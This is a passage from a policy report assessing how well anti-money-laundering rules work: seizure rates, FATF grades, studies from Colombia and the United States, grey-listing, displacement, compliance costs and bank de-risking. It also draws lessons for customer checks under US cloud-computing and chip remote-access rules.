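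UNODC then compared the sums governments reported seizing with its estimate of the money available, and concluded that governments seized about 0.2 percent. The estimate of laundered money is much less certain than the seizure figures, but the rate is low whichever estimate one uses. At UNODC's estimate of $1.6 trillion, 0.2 percent is $3.2 billion in seizures. That would be 0.27 percent of the total if criminals laundered 2 percent of world output that year, and 0.11 percent if they laundered 5 percent.

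The result also depends on which crimes count. The journalists' network OCCRP reports UNODC's narrower estimate that transnational organised crime earned 1.5 percent of world output, and that 70 percent of those earnings went through the financial system. The same $3.2 billion would be about 0.5 percent of the earnings that went through the financial system.

Europol published somewhat higher figures in 2016. Between 2010 and 2014, European authorities froze about 2.2 percent of estimated criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 percent. In 2023 Europol still put the share recovered at under 2 percent. *Anti-money laundering: what is success?* (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025) also calls confiscation rates very low.

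Governments can end up keeping much less money than they seize. Judge and Kashyap quote IRS figures for three years of convictions in cases where the main suspect had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing. These cases produced $7.7 billion in seizures but only $225 million in forfeitures, which permanently transfer property to the government. The seizures average about $2.6 billion a year for one American agency, not far below the $3.2 billion that UNODC's estimate implies for the whole world. Comparing seizure rates between years or countries can therefore mislead if the definitions differ or if one of the years includes a few exceptionally large cases.

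It is also hard to say whether laundering is growing. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough, who argues that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering. According to the review, the scale still fits the old range of 2 to 5 percent of output, which suggests that criminal finance has grown along with the world economy. This is weak evidence of a trend, because laundering could have doubled from 2 to 4 percent, or halved from 4 to 2, and stayed within the range.

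### Ronald Pol's case against the policy

The best-known argument that AML policy has failed is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on an economics blog, quotes its main figures. The argument runs as follows:

1. AML policy exists to reduce serious crime committed for profit, so governments should judge it by its effect on crime.
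2. Criminals generate about $3 trillion a year.
3. The policy helps authorities intercept about $3 billion of this, or 0.1 percent.
4. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover.
5. Thirty years of repairs have not solved the problem, so the fault probably lies in the policy's design and not only in how banks apply it.

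Reducing crime is a reasonable test of the system, but governments also use it for other purposes. Judge and Kashyap point out that AML staff and software helped banks respond to the sanctions on Russia. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets, most of which would not count as money recovered from criminals.

Pol acknowledges that the data on criminal money are poor and that his findings cannot be definitive. But even if he had overestimated criminal income tenfold, the recovery rate would be at most 1 percent. His calculation may also overstate the policy's effect, since the police would have recovered some of the $3 billion without help from banks.

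The comparison with compliance costs is less convincing, because it counts recovered money as the only benefit. Imprisoning a trafficker adds nothing to the $3 billion if he has no assets left. A low recovery rate also does not show that the rules are badly designed. HSBC and TD Bank failed to do much of what the existing rules required, so weak enforcement could explain part of the poor result.

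The main objection is that seizures do not measure deterrence. Judge and Kashyap note that a very effective system might seize little because few people try to launder money, while a poor one might seize large sums because many do. Suppose criminals would launder $4 trillion a year without any rules, and the rules prevent a quarter of it. If the police seize $3 billion of the remaining $3 trillion, the seizure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rules prevent nothing, the same $3 billion is 0.075 percent of $4 trillion. The seizure rate is therefore almost the same whether the rules prevent $1 trillion of laundering or none.

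This objection shows that Pol has not proved the policy useless, but it is not evidence that the policy deters anyone. The risk of losing the money is hardly a deterrent, since a dealer with $200,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of losing it has an expected loss of $200. The fear of prison and the cost and trouble of laundering may matter more. If the rules raised a professional launderer's fee from 5 to 15 percent, the dealer would pay an extra $20,000. That might deter some people, but only a study of their behaviour could show whether it does.

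### Grading countries

The FATF gives each country two sets of grades. One shows how well its laws and institutions meet the 40 recommendations. The other, introduced in the FATF's 2013 methodology, covers effectiveness. Assessors visit the country and judge how far it achieves eleven "immediate outcomes", such as confiscating criminal proceeds or preventing the misuse of companies.

Countries generally do better at passing anti-money-laundering laws than at applying them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. About half had adequate laws on identifying companies' owners, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. Nershi (2024) notes that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make laundering a crime. But leaked bank records show serious lapses, including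 Swiss bankers at HSBC who helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In the shell-company experiments, stricter laws only modestly predicted how carefully firms behaved.

In 2016 the FATF called the US AML system well developed and robust. It gave the country the top effectiveness grade for confiscation and the bottom one for knowing who owns companies. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, put more weight on hidden ownership and in 2022 ranked the United States first for financial secrecy. Both assessments may be accurate, because American banks check their customers more closely than many foreign banks do, but those customers can own anonymous companies.

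In a 2018 article quoted by Pol, the sociologist Terence Halliday and the criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argue that what the FATF grades as effectiveness bears little resemblance to what social scientists mean by the word, "how well an intervention does in achieving its goals". In *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist* (2020), they treat the survival of laundering controls as a puzzle, since the controls have spread to nearly every country with little evidence that they achieve their purpose. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), Pol makes the related argument that the FATF labels activities, such as investigations and inspections, as outcomes.

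The number of prosecutions is hard to interpret. A country that prosecutes 500 launderers a year may be enforcing the law well, may have a lot of laundering, or may be charging the wrong people. Judge and Kashyap cite research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a law professor, who found that American prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to minor drug cases, which lengthened the sentences. Such cases would raise the number of prosecutions without doing much to stop professional launderers.

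The grades are still useful for finding gaps in a country's system. The FATF identified hidden company ownership as a major American weakness four years before Congress voted for an ownership register. However, a grade cannot show whether closing such a gap reduces crime. The FATF began a fifth round of evaluations in late 2025 that puts more weight on effectiveness, but its grades will have the same limitation unless countries collect data on crime as well as enforcement.

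### Colombia: less money in the banks

Better evidence comes from studies that compare places a rule affected strongly with places it affected less. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

(change in the more exposed places) − (change in the less exposed places)

This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national recession. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

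Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) used this method in *Drug money and bank lending* to study a rule that Colombia introduced in 2008, which required banks to set up systems for identifying and managing laundering risk. Nobody records how much drug money the banks in each municipality hold, so they used the amount of cocaine the authorities had confiscated there before the rule as a proxy. They then compared bank deposit growth in municipalities with more and less drug activity.

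After the rule, deposits grew more slowly in municipalities with more drug activity. Where drug activity was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between municipalities), deposit growth was 1.2 percentage points lower, a drop equal to 12.4 percent of the average growth rate before the rule. The effect became noticeable only about 18 months after the rule, when prosecutors began receiving many more laundering cases, so enforcement probably mattered more than the written rule.

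Slutzky and colleagues also found an effect on honest businesses. Banks that had relied on deposits from drug areas cut their lending in municipalities with little or no drug trade. To separate this from a fall in firms' demand for loans, the researchers compared banks lending in the same place at the same time. They also matched bank loans to the accounts of more than 20,000 firms for 2006 to 2014. Among small firms, one standard deviation more exposure to the affected banks went with further falls of 9.3 percent in sales and 24.3 percent in debt. Their employment also fell.

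The study is good evidence that AML rules can keep suspect money out of banks, but it does not show that Colombians produced or sold less cocaine. It cites a UN estimate that the country could have produced 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, up 31 percent from 2016. Many things besides banking rules affect that figure, and production might have been even higher without those rules, but traffickers evidently still had ways to use their money.

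### The United States: different banks, similar crime

*The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) studies the tougher American enforcement that began around the HSBC settlement of December 2012. It compares counties the government had designated as High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, about 17 percent of all counties, with other counties from 2010 to 2016. The rules were the same everywhere, but banks in the drug-trafficking counties faced more laundering risk.

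Small banks' presence in those counties, measured by branches, fell by nearly 3 percent, while large banks expanded. The total number of branches and most types of lending did not change noticeably relative to other counties. Large banks increased their lending to small firms and households enough to make up for the small banks' withdrawal. The number of small businesses grew, and house asking prices rose by about 5 percent relative to other counties. These results differ from those in Colombia, perhaps because the United States had large banks ready to replace the lenders that left.

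Crime did not noticeably change. Ağca and colleagues tested eight measures of crime from FBI statistics, including murder, robbery and theft. The estimates ranged from a 4.5 percent fall in burglary to a 3.7 percent rise in car theft. Only the burglary result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only by a lenient standard that about one test in ten would meet by chance, so one such result in eight tests is not surprising.

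The study does not rule out an effect on crime. Its estimate for violent crime is close to zero but imprecise, and is compatible with a rise or fall of roughly 10 percent. The figures also leave out drug trafficking, fraud and laundering itself, which AML rules are more likely to affect than burglary. Because the study compares counties, it would also miss any reduction in crime that was the same across the country.

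The share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) from the drug-trafficking counties rose from 74 percent in 2012 to about 80 percent over the next two years. Stricter enforcement may have produced more information without reducing street crime. But Ağca and colleagues caution that the additional reports could reflect better detection, defensive filing or more laundering at large banks.

Police action against criminal businesses is a useful comparison for bank checks. Buchetti, Fabrizi and colleagues (2025) use 38 anti-Mafia operations to study how dismantling Mafia-connected firms affects bank lending and local productivity. Any measured benefit comes from removing the firms, so it can't be credited to due diligence. A government choosing between more bank checks and more police would need to know what each achieves per dollar in the same country.

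### Countries on the grey list

The FATF's "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their AML systems. Foreign banks may check a listed country's customers more closely or stop dealing with its banks, although the listing does not prohibit any payment.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki's *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* uses monthly records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. After a country joined the grey list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent. The number it sent did not change, and there was little evidence of an effect on trade. Payments from other countries with weak AML systems were more likely to fall, which does not fit well with the theory that careful banks in well-regulated countries are enforcing the list.

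Some studies using annual data found that FATF listing had no consistent effect on financial flows. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, argue that annual data can hide what happens when the FATF publishes the list, and that banks may react earlier, during the evaluation. They compared flows around the listing with the flows expected from economic conditions, and separately looked for a sudden break at the publication date.

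The first method showed that inflows of bank money and capital fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly output, or $130 million to $260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. The second showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the listing date. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui say that they are measuring market pressure, not a reduction in laundering or other crime.

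Payments could also fall because their senders found another route. Suppose a trading company in Frankfurt stops paying a supplier in a listed country directly and instead pays the supplier's sister company in Dubai, which sends the money on. Recorded payments from Germany to the listed country then fall by one. Payment totals alone do not distinguish payments that the listing stopped from those it delayed or sent through a third country. The Tax Justice Network reports a regional analysis in which flows to and from international financial centres, which neither the FATF nor the European Union listed, grew significantly, while flows to listed countries did not grow. This is consistent with rerouting, but much of the growth could be ordinary business.

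### When wrongdoers go elsewhere

Displacement happens when a rule moves wrongdoing to another firm, method or place instead of preventing it. Judge and Kashyap describe a system in which launderers seek the weakest link. As banks became stricter, money transmitters, property, casinos and cryptocurrency exchanges became more attractive to them. FinCEN said in 2013 that AML duties applied to virtual currencies, but enforcement was slow. In November 2023, Binance, then the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement with FinCEN. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said Binance's failures had let money reach terrorists, cybercriminals and child abusers.

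Judge and Kashyap cite five features that the researchers Michael Freeman and Moyara Ruehsen use to compare methods of moving money: volume, risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed. A courier can carry $200,000 in cash across a border, but moving $200 million that way takes far more time and people. Switching away from banks therefore usually has drawbacks for launderers, and a rule that forces them to use a slower or riskier method may do some good.

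The effect of a rule after displacement is

net reduction = share blocked × (1 − share of the blocked activity that moves elsewhere)

If banks block 40 percent of laundering and three-quarters of that moves to money transmitters, total laundering falls by 10 percent. A study that looked only at banks would show a 40 percent reduction because it would miss the laundering that moved.

Displacement can also distort a comparison between places. Suppose a rule drives 5 percent of one county's drug trade into a neighbouring county of the same size. Trade falls 5 percent in the first and rises 5 percent in the second, so a difference-in-differences study would show a 10 percent reduction even though the total has not changed. Ağca and colleagues repeated their banking analysis using only neighbouring counties for comparison and got similar results, but their crime analysis did not track where criminals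 went.

The researchers checked whether money had moved from banks into businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as bars and restaurants. In drug-trafficking counties, the number of these businesses fell by about 3 percent relative to other industries after enforcement tightened, which is evidence against that kind of displacement. The study does not establish whether launderers turned to foreign banks or cryptocurrency, and criminal money could account for some of the rise in house prices. The researchers think improved credit explains the rise better, because prices rose most in poorer areas.

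International differences in enforcement may also encourage displacement. *Clean Money, High Costs* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Launderers therefore have reason to prefer countries with weak enforcement, where checks are looser and the risk adds less to the cost of a payment.

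### What a compute rule could measure

A rule on large computing clusters could have a better measure of success than the share of criminal money seized, because chip makers know roughly how many advanced chips they have sold, while nobody knows how much criminal money exists. Breaking the 2026 remote-access rule also takes hundreds of chips, which are hard to hide from an examiner who can enter the building.

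BIS could therefore estimate what share of controlled computing power overseas serves Chinese companies without a required licence. Suppose operators have a million such chips, and examiners trace the users of a random sample of 1,000. If 20 are in unlicensed use, the estimate is 2 percent, or 20,000 chips, with a margin of error of about 9,000. In practice the margin would be wider, because chips in the same building often serve the same customer. Examiners would get a more precise estimate by spreading the sample across many data centres than by taking it from a few.

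They would also have to report chips they couldn't find. In a case like Megaspeed's, a survey of known data centres could look reassuring only because the missing chips were elsewhere. Comparing the number sold with the number found would at least show how many were missing. AML officials can't make this comparison because they have no equivalent record of the total amount of dirty money.

Counting the customers that providers reject would have the same problem as counting seizures. A year without rejections might mean that no prohibited customer applied, or that providers did not check. The amount of unlicensed computing is a better measure of whether the rule works, but it could fall simply because developers switched to alternatives. A Chinese developer might use Chinese chips, rent from a data centre in Virginia that the rule appears not to cover, or buy access to someone else's model.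 BIS would need to estimate the use of these alternatives before concluding that Chinese companies had less computing power.

Even a real reduction in the developers' computing power would not show that anyone was safer, because that depends on what they would have done with it and how much they can achieve with less. Chip counts are no use for tracking hackers who rent ordinary servers. A better measure of their activity would be how many attacks investigators trace to rented American servers, counted together with attacks from servers elsewhere so that a move to foreign hosts is not mistaken for a success.

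A fair test also needs figures from before the rule has had its full effect, so BIS should make its first count before the grace period for existing customers ends in February 2027. If it can't inspect every data centre at once, it could choose the first group at random and, a year later, compare the amount of unlicensed computing in that group with the amount in data centres not yet inspected.

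## What compliance costs and who pays

Even a rule that clearly reduced crime might not be worth what it cost. Due diligence has five main kinds of cost, and most studies count only the first:

- Staff and software: the analyst who reviews the car wash's deposits, the program that flags them and the auditor who checks both.
- Customers' time: the hour the owner spends finding incorporation papers and answering questions.
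- Abandoned sign-ups: the business a firm loses when honest customers give up on the form.
- Data-breach exposure: the harm to customers if thieves steal the details a firm has collected.
- Government spending: the officials who read reports, examine firms and process licences.

### Eleven banks in 2018

GAO's 2020 report, which included its survey of investigators, also estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent on AML duties in 2018. A member of Congress requested the study, which was publicly funded. GAO visited each bank and asked staff how long each task took. It multiplied the hours by their pay, then added the cost of outside vendors and the share of each software system's cost that went to AML work. It left out office space, fines and sanctions screening. Eleven banks cannot represent the whole industry. GAO also didn't assess the quality of the banks' AML programs, so a low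 figure could reflect either efficiency or neglect.

The banks' total AML costs ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. Small banks spent a larger share of their budgets on AML work, about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest compared with about 0.6 percent at the three largest.

Customer due diligence was the most expensive duty, at 29 percent of AML spending on average. Reporting to the government took 28 percent, nearly all of it for suspicious activity reports (SARs). Training, audits and internal controls took 18 percent, and software and general consultants 17 percent.

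Checking a new customer cost $15 on average, and between $5 and $44 depending on the bank. A personal account took staff about half an hour. A business account took more than an hour, often because staff had to record the business's owners. The largest bank spent the most per check, so size did not necessarily make each check cheaper.

The cost of a SAR varied far more, from about $300 to almost $18,000. The bank with the cheapest reports mostly reported structuring, which took less than two hours a case. The bank with the most expensive reports filed only two, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. Another bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. On average, monitoring and investigation made up 83 percent of the cost of meeting the SAR requirement. Completing and filing the form made up only 7 percent, so a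 shorter form would save banks very little.

Ten of the 11 banks charged customers no specific fee for anti-money-laundering compliance. The eleventh, a credit union, billed money transmitters and similar businesses monthly for the extra monitoring. Some of the others said they set interest rates and account fees to cover general overheads, so ordinary customers probably pay part of the cost without seeing it.

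### Why other totals are so different

GAO also summarised seven earlier studies. Their sponsors included two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the Credit Union National Association, and two companies that sell compliance products, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Refinitiv. The others came from the audit and consulting firm RSM, the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and the state bank supervisors together with the Federal Reserve. The table gives annual costs.

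| Sponsor and year | Firms covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, 2018 | 14 banks | Median of $600 million for banks with at least $500 billion in assets; $24.8 million for those with $50–200 billion |
| LexisNexis, 2018 | 152 financial firms | Average of $14.1 million for firms with at least $10 billion in assets; $1.2 million for smaller ones |
| RSM, 2017 | 51 small and 11 larger banks | Median of $50,000 for the small banks; $250,000 for those with $10–20 billion in assets |
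| Refinitiv, 2017 | 139 global firms | $93 million each for customer checks alone |
| State supervisors and Federal Reserve, 2017 | 611 community banks | $1.2 billion for all US community banks |
| Heritage Foundation, 2016 | Many kinds of financial firm | $1.5 billion in direct costs, plus $3.2–6.4 billion in indirect costs |
| Credit Union National Association, 2016 | 53 credit unions | Median of about $78,000 each, for staff only |

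LexisNexis's figure for larger firms is 56 times RSM's. Part of the gap arises because LexisNexis's figure is an average, which a few giant firms can pull up, and RSM's is a median. LexisNexis also included insurers and asset managers, and counted the cost of sanctions screening.

Cost estimates from sponsors with a stake in the result are not always outliers. The Bank Policy Institute wants lighter rules, but its estimate of $24.8 million for banks with $50–200 billion in assets is not far above the $15 million and $21 million that GAO found at the two largest banks it studied. Refinitiv's figure is much harder to reconcile with GAO's, even accounting for the size of the firms it surveyed.

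Heritage started from official estimates of the hours each duty takes, which agencies such as FinCEN prepare under federal paperwork law. Such estimates can miss much of the cost if they focus on the form, because filing a SAR accounts for little of its cost. Heritage tried to correct for this by assuming that 10 to 20 percent of the country's 257,000 compliance officers work full time on AML. At least two-thirds of its total depends on that assumption.

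The largest recent estimate is more than $60 billion a year, from a 2024 survey cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025). It closely matches LexisNexis's estimate of $61 billion for all financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada. Applying GAO's shares of 0.6 to 2 percent to American banks' operating expenses, roughly $460 billion in 2018, gives only $3 billion to $9 billion. That extrapolation is crude and covers only banks, but the gap is too wide to treat $60 billion as the cost of the Bank Secrecy Act.

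Firms would also do some of this work without the law. A bank that monitors payments for fraud can use the same software to look for laundering, and it has to decide how much of the cost to attribute to AML. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a planned voluntary cost survey that would ask about this overlap. The survey would go to 279,715 businesses, such as casinos, insurers and money transmitters, but not to banks, and would take each business about eight hours. FinCEN has said that the answers may support deregulation, which gives firms a reason to report high costs. The Treasury has since narrowed the first round to money services businesses, which will receive the survey through their trade associations, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). This may raise the response rate,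 but it will probably miss many small businesses that belong to no association.

### Commerce's estimate for cloud providers

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its cloud proposal would cost American firms between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because Commerce did not know how many firms and accounts the rule would cover. It calculated the cost of identity checks as

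firms × new accounts per firm × cost per account

Each account check costs $38.94, which pays for about 20 minutes of an operations manager's time. At the low end, 20 firms each check 100 accounts a year, for a total of $77,880. At the high end, 1,837 firms each check 1,000 accounts a year, for a total of $71.5 million.

The true cost could exceed the high estimate. Commerce counted every American telecommunications reseller, although it thought most would not be affected, so the number of firms is probably too high. But its assumption of 1,000 new accounts a year is far too low for a big cloud company or web host, particularly under a rule that covers free trials. Commerce also included only the time of managers and lawyers, leaving out engineers, identity-checking software and secure storage, and it gave no figure for lost customers. It said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits,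 so nobody could tell from its analysis whether they would justify even the low estimate.

Commerce expected to spend $409,200 of public money reviewing firms' notifications. But its stated inputs, 500 notifications with two officials each spending ten hours on every one at $102.30 an hour, come to $1.02 million. Both figures cover only the review of paperwork, not inspections. An inspection program for 200 providers might need 47 to 110 examiners, who would cost about $10 million to $23 million a year at the same hourly rate.

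### The trade group's objections

i2Coalition, whose members would have had to pay, argued that Commerce had vastly underestimated the burden. It cited a survey of global banks by Fenergo, a seller of compliance software, in which one customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

GAO's figures for 11 banks do not support that comparison. Ten of the banks spent less than Commerce's $39 per account, although GAO counted software separately. Fenergo's respondents were checking a different kind of customer. Nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 people on this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even 500 people completing 4,000 reviews would finish only eight each per month, which suggests complicated corporate clients. Fenergo's figures are a reasonable guide to the cost of checking a company that wants thousands of chips, but not a person who wants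 to host a blog.

i2Coalition was on firmer ground about the number of accounts. If providers opened 10 million covered accounts a year, checks at $39 each would cost $390 million, more than twice Commerce's highest total for the whole rule.

The group also said that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program, whereas Commerce allowed 80 hours and $9,440. The $1 million figure comes from a single member. Ready-made tools can be inexpensive. One small credit union in GAO's study spent about $1,000 a year on software that verified new customers' identities, though it opened fewer than 200 accounts a year. A web host that signs up strangers automatically has to connect the tool to its ordering and billing systems and deal with every failed check. Most small hosts would probably spend well above Commerce's figure and well below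 $1 million.

Banking figures are much less useful for privacy, because GAO did not try to measure its value. Suppose a provider holds a million customers' details, has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking them all, and a leak would do $50 of harm per customer on average. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per customer. Some customers would suffer far more harm than the average, such as an activist in Belarus whose home address and login records reach the police. i2Coalition pointed out that people under repressive governments rely on some of the services the rule would cover, including proxies. They can do without a proxy more easily than a bank account, but losing access to one may put them in danger.

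Identity checks could harm people who never rent a server. i2Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee's warning that such checks would expand the market for stolen identities. The committee was writing in 2023 about a scheme that collected national identification details, but stolen American identities would also be useful under the 2024 version.

i2Coalition's last objection was that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, which could offer lower prices and ask fewer questions. American banks face less of this risk, because banks almost everywhere must identify their customers too. Suppose 100,000 foreigners a year each want a $20-a-month server, and checking each one costs $15. The checks cost $1.5 million. If just over 6 percent of the applicants gave up or went elsewhere, the provider would lose more than that in a year's revenue. How many would leave is unknown,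 but the loss could easily matter more than the compliance work.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of a research centre at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks but wanted Commerce to delay the AI reporting duties until allies adopted matching rules. The delay would protect the part of the market where a few large foreign customers bring in the most money, but it would also leave the government without the reports until the allies acted.

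The objection about lost business is weaker against the 2026 remote-access rule, because that rule applies wherever the chips are. A European data centre with Nvidia hardware has the same duty as an American company's data centre next door, so a customer trying to avoid the checks would have to find a provider with chips outside American control. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects both operators and chip exporters to investigate customers, so an operator in Portugal and its supplier might each pay lawyers to look into the same customer.

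### Every account or only the largest

Checking every cloud account is like retail banking, where each check has to be quick and cheap. Checking only very large chip customers is more like reviewing a commercial loan, where a bank may spend weeks on the borrower's accounts and owners because the loan is big enough to cover the cost.

The next table compares the two, using GAO's $15 average for an ordinary account and an assumed $20,000 for a thorough investigation of a large customer. The customer numbers are also assumed. The chip customers pay $2 per chip-hour all year, and the ordinary customers pay $20 a month.

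| Who gets checked | Checks a year | Cost of each | Total | Share of the customer's annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new account | 10 million | $15 | $150 million | 6.25% |
| Customers with at least 152 H100s | 5,000 | $20,000 | $100 million | 0.75% |
| Customers with at least 758 H100s | 500 | $20,000 | $10 million | 0.15% |

The most expensive check has the smallest total cost and is the easiest for a customer to absorb. The middle row uses the lower threshold BIS would need to detect a customer splitting its chips among five operators. Lowering the threshold that far multiplies the total cost by ten, so BIS might do better to ask for a short report on smaller customers and fully investigate only those whose combined rentals exceed the limit.

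A rule aimed at hackers would be the expensive kind because it would have to cover the customers in the first row, where a $15 check costs more than a customer pays in three weeks.

### Whether fixed costs favour the largest firms

Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they stay much the same however many customers a firm has. Nine of the 11 banks GAO studied paid outside auditors about $14,000 each on average, a trivial sum for a large bank. The smallest credit union, with seven employees, searched its records by hand for the names on FinCEN's 28 lists of suspects that year. This took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours in all, and accounted for almost a third of its AML costs. Most of the banks that used software needed an hour or less per list.

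Some costs do grow with the size of the firm. That credit union spent less than $100 preparing for FinCEN's beneficial ownership rule, while the largest bank in the study spent $3.7 million.

A small web host could still be at a serious disadvantage. If it has $5 million in annual revenue and i2Coalition's $1 million estimate is right, setting up a program would take 20 percent of that. A rival with $5 billion in revenue could spend fifty times as much and use only 1 percent. If the small host could buy and install a suitable tool for $20,000, its share would fall to 0.4 percent. The burden on small hosts therefore depends largely on whether vendors sell tools they can use without rebuilding their sign-up systems.

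Fixed costs matter much less for firms that rent out large clusters. A neocloud with three customers at the 758-chip limit would take in about $40 million a year. A compliance officer at $200,000 and three investigations at $20,000 each would cost it about 0.65 percent of that revenue.

Commerce considered exempting small firms from the proposed cloud rule but decided against it because attackers could then rent from those firms. But according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a firm that only resold another American provider's services could adopt that provider's identification program by agreement. The reseller would not have to design its own program, though it would still have to make sure someone checked its customers. A small host that owned its servers would have to write its own program or apply for the exemption for firms that deter abuse.

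## De-risking: how due diligence shuts out whole groups of customers

De-risking means closing or refusing accounts for a whole group of customers instead of judging each customer's risk. A bank can do this to avoid the cost of checking risky customers. Most studies of compliance costs leave out the harm de-risking does, because it falls on people who are no longer customers.

### Four reasons to close an account

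Suppose a small firm in Minneapolis sends money to Somalia for its customers, and its bank closes the account. The bank might have any of four reasons:

- Evidence: the bank found that the firm had falsified senders' names.
- Ordinary unprofitability: the account costs more to run than it brings in, even before any AML work.
- Politics: the bank's managers dislike the owner's views or lawful business.
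- De-risking: the bank has stopped serving all small money transmitters and never looked at this one's records.

The owner may be unable to tell which reason applied, because banks often close such accounts without explanation.

The Treasury's definition of de-risking concentrates on "wholesale, indiscriminate" decisions about broad categories of customers. Congress uses a broader one. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk (2023), also covers a bank that drops a single customer rather than manage the risk, and it lists profitability and unclear expectations among the causes. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* objects that the Treasury's definition leaves out a bank that rejects one customer after a superficial look. That definition also leaves out a customer who has no account because every bank examined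 them carefully and then refused them.

De-risking is hardest to distinguish from ordinary unprofitability, because AML checks are part of what makes an account unprofitable.

### Why refusing everyone can pay

Suppose a bank serves 1,000 small money transmitters. Each pays $2,000 a year in fees and costs $1,500 to check and monitor, which leaves a profit of $500. One of the 1,000 is laundering money, the bank's checks miss it, and the bank can expect a $1 million fine. The group earns the bank $500,000 and costs it $1 million, so the bank does better by refusing all of them, although 999 are honest. Refusing pays whenever

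chance of a missed offender × fine > profit per customer

A more thorough check could save the honest firms' accounts, but only if it is cheap.

| Customer | Chance of a missed offender | Expected fine | Profit after checks | Bank's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transmitter | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | Refuse |
| The same, with a better check costing $300 more | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $200 | Keep |
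| The same, with a better check costing $600 more | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | −$100 | Refuse |
| Large transmitter | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Keep |

The large transmitter is ten times as likely as a small one to be an offender the bank fails to catch, but it keeps its account because it earns the bank more money.

In Takáts's model of suspicious activity reports, a very high fine leads a bank to report everyone. When a bank is deciding which customers to accept, such a fine leads it to refuse everyone for much the same reason, since nobody fines a bank for turning away an honest customer. Just Security describes a similar imbalance for bank examiners, who face consequences if a bank helps a criminal but none if it drops a charity.

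### The Mexican border

In 2018 GAO published a study of banks along the border with Mexico, where cash use and cross-border payments are common. GAO surveyed 406 banks nationwide, including the 115 that operated in the region. An estimated 80 percent (plus or minus 11 points) of the border banks had closed accounts for AML reasons between 2014 and 2016.

Many of these closures followed some evidence about the customer. GAO estimates that 93 percent of border banks closed accounts because they had filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on those accounts, and 80 percent because customers had not answered questions adequately. But a SAR records a suspicion, which may be mistaken. Three of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of SARs, ranging from one to four. Some banks also admitted filing SARs on activity they did not think was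 suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. A customer could therefore lose an account because of such a report.

The banks' reasons for turning customers away are better evidence of de-risking. About three-quarters of border banks limited or refused accounts for money services businesses. When asked why they restricted high-risk types of business, 80 percent of the banks cited the greater attention those businesses drew from regulators. One bank stopped serving wholesalers that sold used clothing to Mexican buyers because it could not tell where the buyers' cash came from.

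These answers show that regulation influenced banks' decisions, but not how many customers would have kept their accounts under lighter rules. The very large banks that supplied figures closed less than half a percent of their accounts for AML reasons in 2016. Even that small a share could include most of the firms in a small trade.

GAO also modelled branch closures in every US county that had a bank. Other things being equal, a county designated as a High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area was about 11 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year. The most urban counties were 22 percentage points more likely to lose one than the most rural, which fits the spread of mobile banking. GAO said its model could not isolate the effect of AML rules, because a county with many SARs may have more crime as well as more compliance work. GAO also asked ten border banks about closures,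 and six said AML problems had played no part.

Ağca and colleagues' later study found that large banks expanded in the drug-trafficking counties that small banks left, which is another reason for caution. But averages can hide local losses. Calexico, a California border town, lost five of its six bank branches between 2013 and 2016.

### Correspondent banks and exporters

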